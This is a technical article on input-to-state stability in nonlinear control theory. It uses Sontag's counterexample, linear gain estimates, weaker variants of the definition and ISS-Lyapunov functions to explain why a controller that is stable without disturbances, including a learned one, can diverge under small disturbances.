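# Input-to-state stability and the robustness of learned controllers to disturbances

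## How a stable controller can fail under a small disturbance

Input-to-state stability (ISS) is a property of dynamical systems that receive outside signals, such as an aircraft in wind or a robot arm whose motor delivers slightly the wrong torque. Roughly, a system has the property if the effect of its starting state dies away and its state then stays within a bound that depends only on the size of those signals. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced it in 1989. Researchers now also apply it to learned controllers, both to show that a physical system stays bounded under a trained controller and to show that the training process tolerates errors in its calculations.

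Ordinary stability does not guarantee robustness to disturbances. A controller can bring an undisturbed nonlinear system to rest from every starting point and still fail to do so when there is a disturbance, even one that fades to zero. After a few definitions, an example with one state variable will show this.

### The feedback loop and what disturbs it

The state x of a system is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines its future behaviour. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity. A controller is a rule that takes the measured state and returns a control action u, such as a motor torque. The action changes the state, the controller receives a new measurement, and the cycle repeats. The system and its controller together form the closed loop. An equilibrium is a state in which the closed loop remains if nothing disturbs it. By convention, the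 equilibrium is at x = 0, so |x|, the size of the state, is the distance from where the system should be.

A learned controller, or policy, is a rule of this kind whose parameters are learned from data through reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward), imitation of an expert, or direct optimisation of a cost function. After training, the policy is a fixed function, and the physics of the loop does not depend on how that function was obtained. But an engineer who derives a control law by hand can usually explain each term, while the evidence that a neural network with thousands of weights behaves well is mostly a record of training and test runs.

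Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the general loop in discrete time as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)),  y(k) = h(x(k), v(k)),

where k counts time steps, y is the sensor reading, w is a disturbance to the process and v is measurement noise. Wind, friction and an unexpected payload belong in w. Sensor noise and delay belong in v, and they matter because the controller then responds to a state that the system is not in. Actuators add a third entry point: the controller computes u, but the motor applies u + d. (Here d stands for a disturbance in continuous time and w for one in discrete time.) Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a benchmark for reinforcement learning around much the same division, with separate modules that corrupt the observation, the action or the environment. The environment module can change gravity,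 wind or the length of a simulated robot's torso.

Model error is also a disturbance, though a less obvious one. If an engineer designs a controller on an approximate model, or trains it in a simulator, the real system moves a little differently at every step than the model or simulator predicts. Schoellig and colleagues include that difference in w along with the external disturbances and assume a bound on the total. The difference usually depends on the state and the control, so an engineer should check that the bound holds.

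Errors in the learning algorithm disturb the training process rather than the physical loop. Many policies are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers a cost, but the computed direction is never quite right. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable*, list round-off, noisy measurements, limited samples and approximations in auxiliary computations among the causes. They treat the algorithm itself as a dynamical system, in which the state is the vector of parameters, a time step is one update, and the disturbance is the error in the gradient. A bound on that system limits how far from the best parameters training can end up. It doesn't directly show whether the robot stays upright in wind, which depends on the physical loop under the finished controller.

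### Stability without disturbances

An equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it. It is asymptotically stable if those trajectories also converge to it, and globally asymptotically stable if it is stable and trajectories converge to it from every starting point. Convergence alone does not guarantee stability, because a system that always returns to equilibrium eventually could still move far away first, even when it starts very close.

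Control theorists state all this in one inequality, using three classes of comparison functions. A function of class K is continuous, equals zero at zero and strictly increases. An example is r/(1+r), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A function of class K-infinity also grows without limit, as r² does. A function of class KL takes a size r and a time t. It is a class K function of r at each fixed t, and it decreases to zero as t grows at each fixed r. The standard example is r·e^(−t).

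Global asymptotic stability then means that some class KL function β satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t)

for every starting state and every t ≥ 0. At t = 0 the right-hand side limits the excursion, and the limit is small when the start is close to equilibrium. As t grows, the right-hand side goes to zero and takes the state with it. For the system x' = −x, where x' is the rate of change of x, the solution is x(t) = x(0)·e^(−t), so β(r, t) = r·e^(−t) works with nothing to spare. Exponential decay is also less special than it looks. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, notes that above every class KL function lies another of the form α₂(α₁(r)·e^(−t)), with α₁ and α₂ of class K-infinity.

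There is no d anywhere in the inequality. It describes the closed loop with all disturbances switched off.

### Sontag's counterexample

Take a system with one state variable,

x' = x + (x² + 1)u.

With u = 0 the state grows exponentially, so the system needs a controller. Feedback linearisation, the textbook approach, cancels the factor x² + 1 and leaves simple dynamics. Here the control law u = −2x/(x² + 1) gives x' = x − 2x = −x, which is globally asymptotically stable and converges exponentially from every initial state.

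Now let the actuator add an error d to the command, so that u = −2x/(x² + 1) + d. The closed loop becomes

x' = −x + (x² + 1)d.

Sontag chooses the disturbance d(t) = 1/√(2t+2), which starts at about 0.71 and tends to zero, and the starting state x(0) = √2. The solution is x(t) = √(2t+2). To check, differentiate it: the left-hand side is x' = 1/√(2t+2). On the right, x² + 1 equals 2t + 3, so

−√(2t+2) + (2t+3)/√(2t+2) = (−(2t+2) + 2t + 3)/√(2t+2) = 1/√(2t+2).

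The two sides of the equation agree. As time passes, the disturbance approaches zero while the state grows without bound. After 49 units of time, the disturbance has fallen to 0.1 and the state has risen to 10. After 4,999 units, the disturbance is 0.01 and the state is 100.

The state diverges even without the first moments, when d is still fairly large. Starting the same solution at a later time gives x(0) = 100 and a disturbance that never exceeds 0.01, and the state still diverges. However small the bound on the disturbance, there is a starting state far enough out that some disturbance within the bound drives the state to infinity.

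A constant disturbance does worse. With d = 1 the equation is x' = x² − x + 1 = (x − ½)² + ¾, so the state rises at a rate of at least ¾ wherever it is. From x(0) = 0, the equilibrium itself, the solution is

x(t) = ½ + (√3/2)·tan((√3/2)t − π/6),

and the tangent becomes infinite at t = 4π/(3√3), or about 2.42. No starting state lasts longer than 2π/√3, about 3.63 units of time. A real machine would hit a limit or break before then, but the model has no solution past that point.

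The disturbance is small compared with the state, but it is similar in size to the control action. Far from equilibrium, the factor x² + 1 makes the actuator so powerful that the control law uses only small commands. At x = 100 the command is about −0.02. Half of that offsets the system's own tendency to move away from equilibrium, and the other half pulls the state back, so a disturbance of 0.01 cancels the pull. In general, the loop can withstand a disturbance of up to x/(x² + 1) at distance x. This limit is at most ½ and shrinks roughly as 1/x further out. Along Sontag's trajectory the disturbance equals 1/x, which is just above the limit the whole way.

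Sontag's lecture *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior* uses the same example to show that actuator noise can destabilise a loop that is stable without it. Adding the term −x to the control law fixes the problem for this particular system.

### Why linear systems are immune

Suppose the closed loop is linear, x' = Ax + Bd, and stable, which for a matrix A means that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. The solution is then a sum of two pieces, one from the starting state and one from the disturbance, and they do not interact. This leads to the estimate

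|x(t)| ≤ ‖e^(tA)‖·|x(0)| + γ·max|d|,  with γ = ‖B‖·∫‖e^(sA)‖ds,

where the integral runs over s from zero to infinity. It is finite because e^(sA) decays exponentially. So bounded disturbances give bounded states, and a disturbance that tends to zero lets the state tend to zero too. For x' = −x + d the constant γ is 1, and a disturbance of 0.01 can never hold the state further than 0.01 from equilibrium in the long run. In Sontag's system the push is (x² + 1)d, so it grows as the state grows, and faster than the restoring term −x. (The immunity covers outside signals. A large enough error in A itself multiplies the state, and can destabilise a linear loop as well.)

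A small disturbance can destabilize a stable system even without a factor like x² + 1 to amplify it. In *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity*, Teel and Hespanha construct systems whose dynamics grow at most linearly in the state and which, when undisturbed, converge exponentially from every initial state. Adding an arbitrarily small, exponentially decaying disturbance can still drive them to infinity. The paper gives such examples in continuous time, in discrete time and for hybrid systems, which combine the two.

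The problem can also occur in a model of a physical system. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, describes a robot arm that rotates and extends, under a standard controller that pulls the angle and the length towards their targets like damped springs. The arm settles at fixed targets, but certain bounded but moving targets cause what Sontag calls "nonlinear resonance", and the state grows without bound. The outside signal here is the target itself, which nobody would normally think of as an attack on the system.

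### What training and testing would miss

A second system, x' = x + u, under the law u = −2x, also has the undisturbed closed loop x' = −x. From any starting point, its state follows the same trajectory as in Sontag's loop, so no number of undisturbed runs can distinguish the two by their states, and a reward computed from the state gives both the same score. Yet the second loop is linear, and its state stays bounded under any bounded disturbance.

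Training can even favour the fragile law. Among all control signals that bring Sontag's system to zero, u = −2x/(x² + 1) uses the least control energy, meaning the integral of u² over time. To see this, set E(x) = 2x²/(x² + 1). Along any trajectory,

u² + dE/dt = (u + 2x/(x² + 1))².

Integrating from the start until the state reaches zero shows that the energy used equals E(x(0)) plus the integral of a square, which is zero only for this controller. The controller is therefore the correct solution for an optimiser that rewards reaching the target with minimal effort in a simulator without disturbances. But if the objective also penalises x² at each instant, the optimal law approaches u = −x far from equilibrium, and the pull back then grows like x³, enough to outweigh any bounded d.

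Adding a little noise to the tests helps less than one would hope. Sontag's *A remark on the converging-input converging-state property* proves that if a loop is globally asymptotically stable, then every trajectory from a given bounded region ends up as close to equilibrium as desired, provided the disturbance is small enough. This is reassuring for a machine that stays in the region, but it also means that a fragile loop passes modest tests. In the counterexample, if the state starts within 10 of equilibrium and disturbances are at most 0.05, it always settles to within about 0.05 of equilibrium. Under a constant disturbance of 0.05, any state that starts beyond 20 goes to infinity in finite time.

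Simulation may be even less reliable for the systems of Teel and Hespanha. Astolfi (2007), in *A remark on an example by Teel-Hespanha with applications to cascaded systems*, argued that their unstable behaviour may be nongeneric, occurring only for exceptional combinations of initial state and disturbance, so simulations would not reveal it. Instability is easier to detect in Sontag's one-variable system, because any sufficiently strong outward disturbance causes it.

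Small disturbances can also degrade learned policies. Gu and colleagues tested standard reinforcement learning algorithms on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 or 0.15 to the observed state or the action. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, and it fell most for policies trained without noise. A drop in performance does not imply that the state diverges, so these experiments do not establish whether any of the policies has a defect like the one in Sontag's example. The smaller drop after training with noise does not rule out such a defect, because that training covers only the states the simulated robot visits, and Sontag's loop also tolerates small noise within a bounded region.

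## The definition of input-to-state stability

A noisy test covers only the states and disturbances that happen to come up in it. Input-to-state stability requires one bound that holds for all of them. A closed loop x' = f(x, d) is input-to-state stable (ISS) if there are a class KL function β and a class K function γ such that, for every starting state and every bounded disturbance, the solution exists for all t ≥ 0 and satisfies

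|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(max|d|).

Here max|d| is the largest size that the disturbance reaches or approaches. The same pair of functions β and γ has to work for every initial state and every disturbance.

For a discrete-time loop x(k+1) = f(x(k), w(k)), the bound is the same, with k in place of t and w in place of d. Jiang and Wang (2001) characterise the property for this case in *Input-to-state stability for discrete-time nonlinear systems*. The requirement that the solution exist for all time is met automatically in discrete time, because each step only evaluates f. In continuous time, this requirement excludes systems like Sontag's loop, whose state can reach infinity in finite time.

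### Reading the bound

The function β describes the transient, the part of the motion that comes from the starting state and dies out. Its value at t = 0 limits how far the state can overshoot. The function γ is the gain, which converts the size of the disturbance into a distance from equilibrium. After a long time, only the γ term remains in the bound.

If there is no disturbance, the gain term is zero and the bound becomes the inequality for global asymptotic stability, so an undisturbed ISS system is globally asymptotically stable. If the state also starts at zero, the right-hand side is zero and the state stays there, so zero must be an equilibrium. For this reason *Data-driven input-to-state stabilization* (2024), which designs controllers from measured data, can assume an equilibrium at zero without loss of generality. A trained neural network controller can fail this condition if its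 output at the target state is slightly off, because the loop then comes to rest somewhere else and cannot be ISS about the target.

Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, asks whether the solution of a disturbed system exists for all time, whether it is bounded, whether a small disturbance leads to a small state, and whether the state tends to zero when the disturbance does. For ISS systems the answer is always yes, and only the last case needs an argument. The ISS bound also holds from any later time T, with x(T) as the starting state and only the disturbance after T counted. Once the transient from x(T) has died out, the size of the state is at most γ evaluated at the largest disturbance after T. If the disturbance tends to zero, choosing a later T makes this limit as small as one likes, so the state tends to zero too. Sontag's loop, in which the disturbance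 faded while the state grew, is therefore not ISS.

Some authors write the bound with a maximum instead of a sum:

|x(t)| ≤ max{β(|x(0)|, t), γ(max|d|)}.

The two forms define the same property, because a + b is never more than max{2a, 2b}. But their functions differ, so a gain from one form can be up to twice the gain from the other. The gain need only rise by a tenth if a much larger transient term is acceptable, since a + b ≤ max{11a, 1.1b}.

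The maximum form suits the repaired version of Sontag's loop, in which the control law has an extra term −x. The closed loop is then

x' = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d.

While |x| is at least max|d|, the disturbance term is at most (x² + 1)|x| = |x|³ + |x|. The other two terms pull back with strength 2|x| + |x|³, so |x| falls at a rate of at least |x|. It decays at least as fast as e^(−t) until it reaches max|d|, and it can't rise above that level again. So

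|x(t)| ≤ max{|x(0)|·e^(−t), max|d|},

and the gain is γ(r) = r. Disturbances of at most 0.01, which could destabilise the original loop, now leave the state within 0.01 of equilibrium in the long run.

### The linear case, with numbers

For a stable linear system x' = Ax + Bd, the estimate given earlier is already an ISS bound, with gain ‖B‖·∫‖e^(sA)‖ds. Dashkovskiy, Efimov and Sontag (2011), in *Input to State Stability and Allied System Properties*, make its constants explicit. Stability means that some a ≥ 1 and b > 0 satisfy ‖e^(tA)‖ ≤ a·e^(−bt), so the integral is at most a/b and

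|x(t)| ≤ a·e^(−bt)·|x(0)| + (a‖B‖/b)·max|d|.

The transient decays exponentially, and the gain is linear with slope a‖B‖/b. This slope is large when the decay rate b is small, because the effects of past disturbances take longer to fade.

A large a has the same effect and is easier to overlook. In the system x₁' = −x₁ + 100x₂, x₂' = −x₂ + d, both eigenvalues are −1, but a constant disturbance of d = 0.01 holds x₂ at 0.01 and x₁ at 1, so the gain is at least 100.

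In discrete time the simplest example is

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k).

Applying the rule repeatedly gives

x(k) = 0.9^k·x(0) + w(k−1) + 0.9w(k−2) + … + 0.9^(k−1)·w(0).

The weights on the disturbances add up to less than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so

|x(k)| ≤ 0.9^k·|x(0)| + 10·max|w|.

The gain is 10, so if |w| is at most 0.1, then |x| is at most 1 in the long run. From x(0) = 20, the worst such disturbance leaves the state at 7.6 after 10 steps and at 1.1 after 50.

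No smaller gain would work, because a constant disturbance of 0.1 holds the state at exactly 1 (0.9·1 + 0.1 = 1). This worst case requires a disturbance that always pushes in the same direction. If w alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, the state settles into an oscillation with an amplitude of about 0.05.

### Where the definition comes from

Lyapunov's nineteenth-century stability theory describes how a system without inputs responds to its starting state. From the 1960s, George Zames and others developed a separate theory that treats a system as a map from input signals to output signals. In this theory, a system is stable, roughly, if bounded inputs give bounded outputs. Sontag presents input-to-state stability (ISS) as a way to combine the two theories.

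Input-to-state stability originally had a narrower purpose. Sontag (1989), in *Smooth stabilization implies coprime factorization*, proved that if a smooth feedback law can stabilise a nonlinear system, then the map from the system's inputs to its states has a coprime factorisation. Loosely, the map is a quotient of two stable maps with no unstable part in common. Such factorisations underlie the Youla parametrisation, which describes a family of stabilising controllers in one formula. Sontag introduced input-to-state stability because the proof needed a notion of stability for systems with inputs that was compatible with Lyapunov's.

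In later surveys Sontag motivates the definition differently, by the principle that a notion of stability should survive nonlinear changes of variables. Whether an engineer records a signal in volts or in decibels should not decide whether the system counts as stable. Start from the linear estimate

|x(t)| ≤ c·|x(0)|·e^(−λt) + c·max|d|

and introduce new variables through x = T(z) and d = S(v), where T and S are continuous, have continuous inverses and map zero to zero. There are then class K-infinity functions with α₁(|z|) ≤ |T(z)| ≤ α₂(|z|) and |S(v)| ≤ σ(|v|). Substituting them gives

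α₁(|z(t)|) ≤ c·e^(−λt)·α₂(|z(0)|) + c·σ(max|v|).

Applying the inverse of α₁ to both sides and splitting the sum, which introduces a factor of 2 inside each term, turns this into an ISS bound for z. Comparison functions replace the constants of the linear estimate. The same steps turn an ISS bound into another ISS bound, so further changes of variables preserve ISS.

A change of coordinates can drastically change how the bound on the state grows with the disturbance. In the system x' = −x + d, the state ends up within max|d| of equilibrium. If we describe the same system by z = sinh x, which is almost equal to x near zero and grows exponentially further out, then |z| is at most sinh(max|d|) in the long run. This bound is 0.1002 for a disturbance of 0.1, but about 11,000 for a disturbance of 10. No constant c gives |z| ≤ c·max|d| for all disturbances, so if the definition required a constant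 gain, the system would satisfy it in x but not in z.

Dashkovskiy and colleagues point out that such changes do not preserve exponential stability either. With z = arsinh x, the equation x' = −x becomes z' = −tanh z. Far from equilibrium, z falls at a nearly constant speed of 1, whereas exponential decay would require it to lose a fixed fraction of its size per unit of time.

### The gain can be large

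The definition requires that a finite gain exists but doesn't limit its size. The system x(k+1) = 0.999x(k) + w(k) is ISS with a gain of 1,000, so disturbances of 0.1 can push its state to 100. If the state is a robot's distance in metres from the middle of a corridor, a proof of ISS with that gain is of little use. Sontag deliberately left the size of the gain open, and describes this approach as "topological" as opposed to "metric".

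A nonlinear system may not have a single amplification factor. Dashkovskiy and colleagues give x' = −x³ + d as an example of an ISS system. Under a constant disturbance d, its state settles at the cube root of d. A disturbance of 0.001 therefore produces a state of 0.1, a hundred times larger, while a disturbance of 1,000 produces a state of only 10. Anyone using the gain has to evaluate it at the disturbance level they expect in practice.

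Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, calls ISS a quantitative property because β and γ give bounds on the convergence time and the final deviation. Obtaining numerical bounds requires computing β and γ, but many proofs show only that a suitable pair exists. Grüne (2002) developed a variant of ISS that makes numerical bounds easier to obtain. It builds the decay estimate from a one-dimensional dynamical system, and Grüne used it to derive quantitative stability margins.

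### Equivalent characterisations

Several conditions that look weaker than ISS, or quite different from it, are equivalent to it. Sontag and Wang (1996) proved a number of these equivalences in *New characterizations of input-to-state stability*. A system that satisfies one condition also satisfies the others, but not necessarily with the same functions, so a small gain in one characterisation can become a larger one in another.

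**Stability plus an asymptotic gain.** A system has an asymptotic gain if, for every initial state and every bounded disturbance, the state eventually comes arbitrarily close to the ball of radius γ(max|d|) around equilibrium. Every ISS system has this property, since the transient dies out. Sontag and Wang proved that, conversely, a system with an asymptotic gain is ISS if its equilibrium is stable when undisturbed. One can therefore prove ISS by studying the undisturbed loop near equilibrium and the disturbed loop in the long run, without estimating a convergence rate for either.

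The asymptotic gain condition can be weakened further to require only that every trajectory comes arbitrarily close to the ball at some time, even if it later moves away. Stability must remain a separate requirement because convergence alone does not guarantee it.

The converse is hard to prove because an asymptotic gain allows the settling time to depend on the disturbance. The state might settle after a minute under one disturbance of size 0.1 and after an hour under another, with no upper bound over all such disturbances. ISS requires a single β, and so a single settling time for all disturbances of a given size and all initial states in a given region. Without disturbances, this uniformity follows from compactness because finitely many initial states can represent a bounded region to any desired accuracy, but finitely many signals can't represent all bounded disturbances in this way.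 According to Sontag, the proof relies on a theorem about differential inclusions, which replace the single velocity f(x, d) with the set of all velocities that some admissible disturbance could produce. The theorem relates the stability of an inclusion to that of its convexified version, which also allows mixtures of these velocities.

The argument also depends on the state having finitely many components. Mironchenko cites time-delay systems and infinite networks that are counterexamples to intermediate steps of the proof. A loop with a communication delay is a time-delay system because its state includes part of its recent past, so showing stability and asymptotic gain is not enough in general to establish input-to-state stability.

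**A robustness margin.** A disturbance may depend on the state, as model errors usually do, and may grow with it. A system has a robustness margin if there is a class K-infinity function ρ such that the loop remains globally asymptotically stable under every perturbation satisfying |d| ≤ ρ(|x|), with the same β for all of them. A system is ISS exactly when it has such a margin. Because ρ is class K-infinity, the size of the tolerated perturbation must grow without limit as the state moves away from equilibrium. In Sontag's original loop, it instead shrinks roughly as 1/|x|.

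In the system with gain 10, a perturbation of up to 0.09|x| raises the factor from 0.9 to at most 0.99, so the state still converges. With a perturbation of 0.1|x|, the factor can reach 1, and the state then stops converging. The system therefore tolerates perturbations smaller than 0.1|x|, where 0.1 is the reciprocal of the gain.

One can derive the ISS bound from a margin ρ by comparing the state with the radius r at which ρ(r) = max|d|. While the state is outside that radius, the disturbance is within the margin, so the state follows the decaying bound. If the state enters the ball of radius r and later leaves it, it can overshoot to at most β(r, 0). To derive a margin from the ISS bound, one starts with the maximum form of the bound and chooses ρ small enough that γ(ρ(r)) ≤ r/2. The disturbance can then account for at most half of the largest recent state. Once the transient has faded,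 that largest value must have halved, and because this halving repeats, the state converges to zero.

**An integral-to-integral estimate.** Engineers often measure signals by their energy instead of their peak. The corresponding condition is

∫α(|x|) ds ≤ κ(|x(0)|) + ∫γ(|d|) ds,

where both integrals run from 0 to t, the functions α, κ and γ are of class K-infinity, and the estimate must hold for all t. For x' = −x + d it takes one line. The derivative of x² is −2x² + 2xd, which is at most −x² + d², and integrating gives ∫x² ≤ x(0)² + ∫d². Under a lasting disturbance both integrals may grow for ever, so what the estimate then limits is the average of α(|x|) over time.

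Sontag calls the equivalence with ISS "unexpected", and a limit on an average seems much weaker than a limit at every instant. Part of the reason it holds is that the state must at some time come close to the ball where α(|x|) ≤ γ(max|d|). If α(|x|) instead stayed above γ(max|d|) by some fixed amount ε forever, the left-hand side would outgrow the disturbance integral by εt and eventually exceed it by more than κ(|x(0)|), violating the estimate. This is the weakened asymptotic gain from above, and by the theorem of Sontag and Wang it implies ISS once the undisturbed equilibrium is shown to be stable. The forward direction, from ISS to the integral estimate, follows by integrating the inequality for an ISS-Lyapunov function, an energy-like function whose existence is also equivalent to ISS.

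Sontag also reports a theorem that a change of coordinates can replace the nonlinear functions with squares, turning an ISS system into one that satisfies ∫|x|² ≤ |x(0)|² + ∫|d|². The theorem covers every dimension except four and five, which were open when the survey appeared.

### Weaker versions

Many useful loops are not ISS, and control theorists have relaxed the definition in several ways.

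*Local ISS* requires the bound only for starting states near equilibrium and small disturbances. Sontag's original loop has this property. While |x| ≤ 1, the factor x² + 1 is at most 2, so |x| changes at a rate of at most −|x| + 2|d|. For |x(0)| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ ½ this keeps the state inside the region and gives

|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|·e^(−t) + 2·max|d|.

This is no accident, since global asymptotic stability always implies local ISS. A bare statement that a stable loop is locally ISS therefore adds nothing, and the useful information is the size of the region. (Small-disturbance ISS, which limits the disturbance but admits every starting state, is more demanding, and Sontag's loop fails it.)

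*Practical ISS* adds a constant to the bound:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(max|d|) + c.

Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) introduced input-to-state practical stability in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*. It adds a constant c to the ISS bound to cover errors that remain when the outside disturbance is zero, and it reduces to ISS when c = 0. If rounding in the sensor adds an error of up to 0.01 at each step of the system with gain 10, the state may stay as far as 0.1 from equilibrium, so c = 0.1. The trained network with a slightly wrong output at the target may also require a nonzero c.

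The constant also allows a system to be practically ISS when its equilibrium at zero is unstable. In x' = x − x³ + d, the undisturbed state moves away from zero and settles at 1 or −1, but the system is still practically ISS with c = 1. Sontag notes that practical ISS is equivalent to ISS with respect to a bounded set instead of a point, and here that set can be the interval from −1 to 1.

*Integral ISS* limits the effect of a disturbance by its accumulated size instead of its peak:

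α(|x(t)|) ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + ∫γ(|d|) ds.

Sontag's example x' = −arctan x + d is not ISS. The restoring term never exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, so a constant disturbance of 2 pushes the state outwards forever at a speed of at least 0.43. But |x| never grows faster than |d|, so if |d| has a finite integral, the disturbance can move the state only a finite distance. For example, a disturbance of 2 that lasts for 10 units of time moves the state from 0 to about 7.5, and the state then decays back towards 0.

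The same limitation applies to any controller with bounded output acting on the system x' = u + d, because a constant disturbance larger than that bound makes the state grow in magnitude without limit. Learned policies often end in a function such as tanh that keeps the command within the motor's range. Training cannot make this system ISS under such a policy.

Some systems in which the disturbance multiplies the state are also integral ISS but not ISS. Dashkovskiy and colleagues consider x' = −x + xd, whose solution is x(0)·exp(−t + ∫d). With d = 2 the solution grows like e^t, but if the integral of |d| is finite, it decays to zero. Sontag's robot arm is also not ISS, but an estimate of its mechanical energy shows that it is integral ISS.

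Every ISS system is integral ISS, and every integral ISS system is globally asymptotically stable without disturbances. Angeli, Sontag and Wang show in *Further Equivalences and Semiglobal Versions of Integral Input to State Stability* that a system is integral ISS if and only if it is globally asymptotically stable without disturbances and its state stays bounded under disturbances of bounded energy. Sontag's original loop fails the second condition because a disturbance of finite energy can drive its state to infinity.

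Sontag reports a theorem by Angeli that a discrete-time system is integral ISS exactly when it is globally asymptotically stable without disturbances. Proving integral ISS for a controller modelled in discrete time therefore shows only that undisturbed runs converge from every starting state, whereas the same proof in continuous time would also rule out a loop like Sontag's.

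## Lyapunov functions that prove the bound

Checking the ISS bound directly would require solving the system for every starting state and every disturbance, and most nonlinear systems have no closed-form solution. Lyapunov's method for undisturbed systems avoids solving the equations by tracking a scalar function V(x), which behaves like stored energy. If V falls along every trajectory, the state approaches equilibrium. A small change extends the method to systems with disturbances, so that a claim about infinitely many trajectories can be proved by checking an inequality between functions of x and d.

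### Adding the disturbance

For an undisturbed loop x' = f(x), a Lyapunov function V must lie between two class K-infinity functions of the distance from equilibrium,

α₁(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(|x|),

so that V is small exactly when the state is small. It must also decrease. Its rate of change along a trajectory is V' = ∇V(x)·f(x), where ∇V is the gradient, so one can compute V' at any state without knowing where the trajectory goes next. If V' ≤ −α₃(|x|) for some class K function α₃, the loop is globally asymptotically stable.

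With a disturbance the rate becomes V' = ∇V(x)·f(x, d), and V can no longer fall everywhere. At the equilibrium itself V is zero, so a push can only raise it. An ISS-Lyapunov function allows for this in one of two ways. In the implication form, V has to fall only where the state is large relative to the disturbance:

|x| ≥ χ(|d|) implies V' ≤ −α₃(|x|),

with χ of class K. The repaired version of Sontag's loop satisfies this with V = |x| and χ(r) = r, by the calculation given earlier. (This V has a corner at zero. Mironchenko notes that a continuous V is enough to prove ISS.)

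In the dissipative form the inequality holds everywhere, but the disturbance may add to V at a limited rate:

V' ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|d|),

with α of class K-infinity and σ of class K. The name comes from the theory of dissipative systems, in which V is stored energy and an outside signal supplies more of it. Sontag's original loop fails this test with V = x²/2. There V' = −x² + x(x² + 1)d, which has no upper limit over x for any fixed d > 0, so no function of |d| alone can bound the increase.

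The function α must grow without limit. The earlier example x' = −arctan x + d shows why. Sontag uses V = x·arctan x for it, and a short calculation gives

V' ≤ −(arctan |x|)² + (π/2)|d|.

The decrease term stays below (π/2)², so a disturbance above π/2 can outweigh it however far the state is from the origin. An inequality with a bounded α like this one proves integral ISS but not ISS.

### From one form to the other

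To get from the dissipative form to the implication form, set χ(r) = α⁻¹(2σ(r)). If |x| ≥ χ(|d|), then σ(|d|) is at most half of α(|x|), so V' ≤ −½α(|x|). *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023) gives this argument and calls the reverse direction "much harder". The reverse is still manageable for ordinary differential equations with a smooth V. Let σ(r) be the largest value of V' + α₃(|x|) over all states with |x| ≤ χ(r) and disturbances with |d| ≤ r. This value is finite because the region is bounded, and it goes to zero with r. The dissipative inequality then holds inside the region by construction, and outside it the implication form provides the decrease. If α₃ is bounded, one first replaces V by a function of V that grows faster. No fully satisfactory version of this reverse argument exists for systems with infinitely many state variables, such as those governed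 by partial differential equations.

In discrete time the dissipative condition limits the change over one step,

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ −α₃(|x(k)|) + σ(|w(k)|).

Schoellig and colleagues state the condition in this form for learning-based control.

The two forms are equivalent in discrete time when the dynamics are continuous. *Relaxed ISS Small-Gain Theorems for Discrete-Time Systems* (2014) notes that with discontinuous dynamics the implication form no longer proves ISS. Suppose x(k+1) = x(k)/2 when |x(k)| ≥ |w(k)|, and x(k+1) = 1 otherwise. With V = |x| and χ(r) = r, the implication form holds, since V halves whenever the state is at least as large as the disturbance. But under a constant disturbance of 0.001, a state that starts at 1 halves ten times, drops below 0.001 and jumps back to 1, then repeats this cycle forever. A smaller disturbance makes the cycle longer, but the state still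 returns to 1. Any gain would therefore have to be close to 1 even for tiny disturbances, whereas a class K function must go to 0 as the disturbance does.

This problem does not arise in continuous time, because the state cannot jump over the level at which V starts to fall. The problem matters for learned controllers because a policy that picks from a finite list of actions makes the closed loop discontinuous. Grüne and Sigurani (2014) use a stronger implication form that also limits how far V may rise when the state is small relative to the disturbance. This form characterises ISS without any continuity assumption. The dissipative form needs no extra condition, because its inequality already covers small states.

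### The Sontag–Wang theorem

In 1995 Sontag and Wang proved that a system x' = f(x, d) is ISS if and only if it has an ISS-Lyapunov function. The function can even be infinitely differentiable. Dashkovskiy and colleagues add that one can always choose V so that V' ≤ −V + θ(|d|) for some class K function θ. In discrete time, likewise, every ISS system has a V that shrinks by a fixed factor at each step, apart from the disturbance term. An engineer who looks only for functions of this simple kind therefore excludes no ISS system in principle. (A version of the theorem for small-disturbance ISS underlies some results on training algorithms.)

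In practice, we use V to derive the bound rather than the reverse. The proof in *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* starts from the implication form. Let D = max|d|, and let S be the set of states with V(x) ≤ α₂(χ(D)).

No trajectory can leave S. On its boundary and outside it, α₂(|x|) ≥ V(x) ≥ α₂(χ(D)), so |x| ≥ χ(D) and V is falling. To get out, V would have to rise through levels at which it falls. So S is an invariant set, and inside it α₁(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(χ(D)), which gives

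|x| ≤ α₁⁻¹(α₂(χ(D))).

Outside S, the state is large enough for the decrease condition to apply. Since |x| ≥ α₂⁻¹(V), the condition implies V' ≤ −α₃(α₂⁻¹(V)), an inequality in V alone. Compare V with the solution of the one-variable equation y' = −α₃(α₂⁻¹(y)) that starts at y(0) = V(x(0)). V can never overtake y, and y decreases to zero at a pace that depends only on where it starts. Write y(t) = β₀(y(0), t), with β₀ of class KL. As long as the trajectory is outside S,

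|x(t)| ≤ α₁⁻¹(β₀(α₂(|x(0)|), t)).

Every trajectory obeys the decaying estimate until it enters S, if it ever does, and the constant estimate from then on. The state is bounded in both phases, so it can't reach infinity in finite time and the solution exists for all t. Together the two estimates are the ISS bound in its maximum form, with the gain

γ(r) = α₁⁻¹(α₂(χ(r))).

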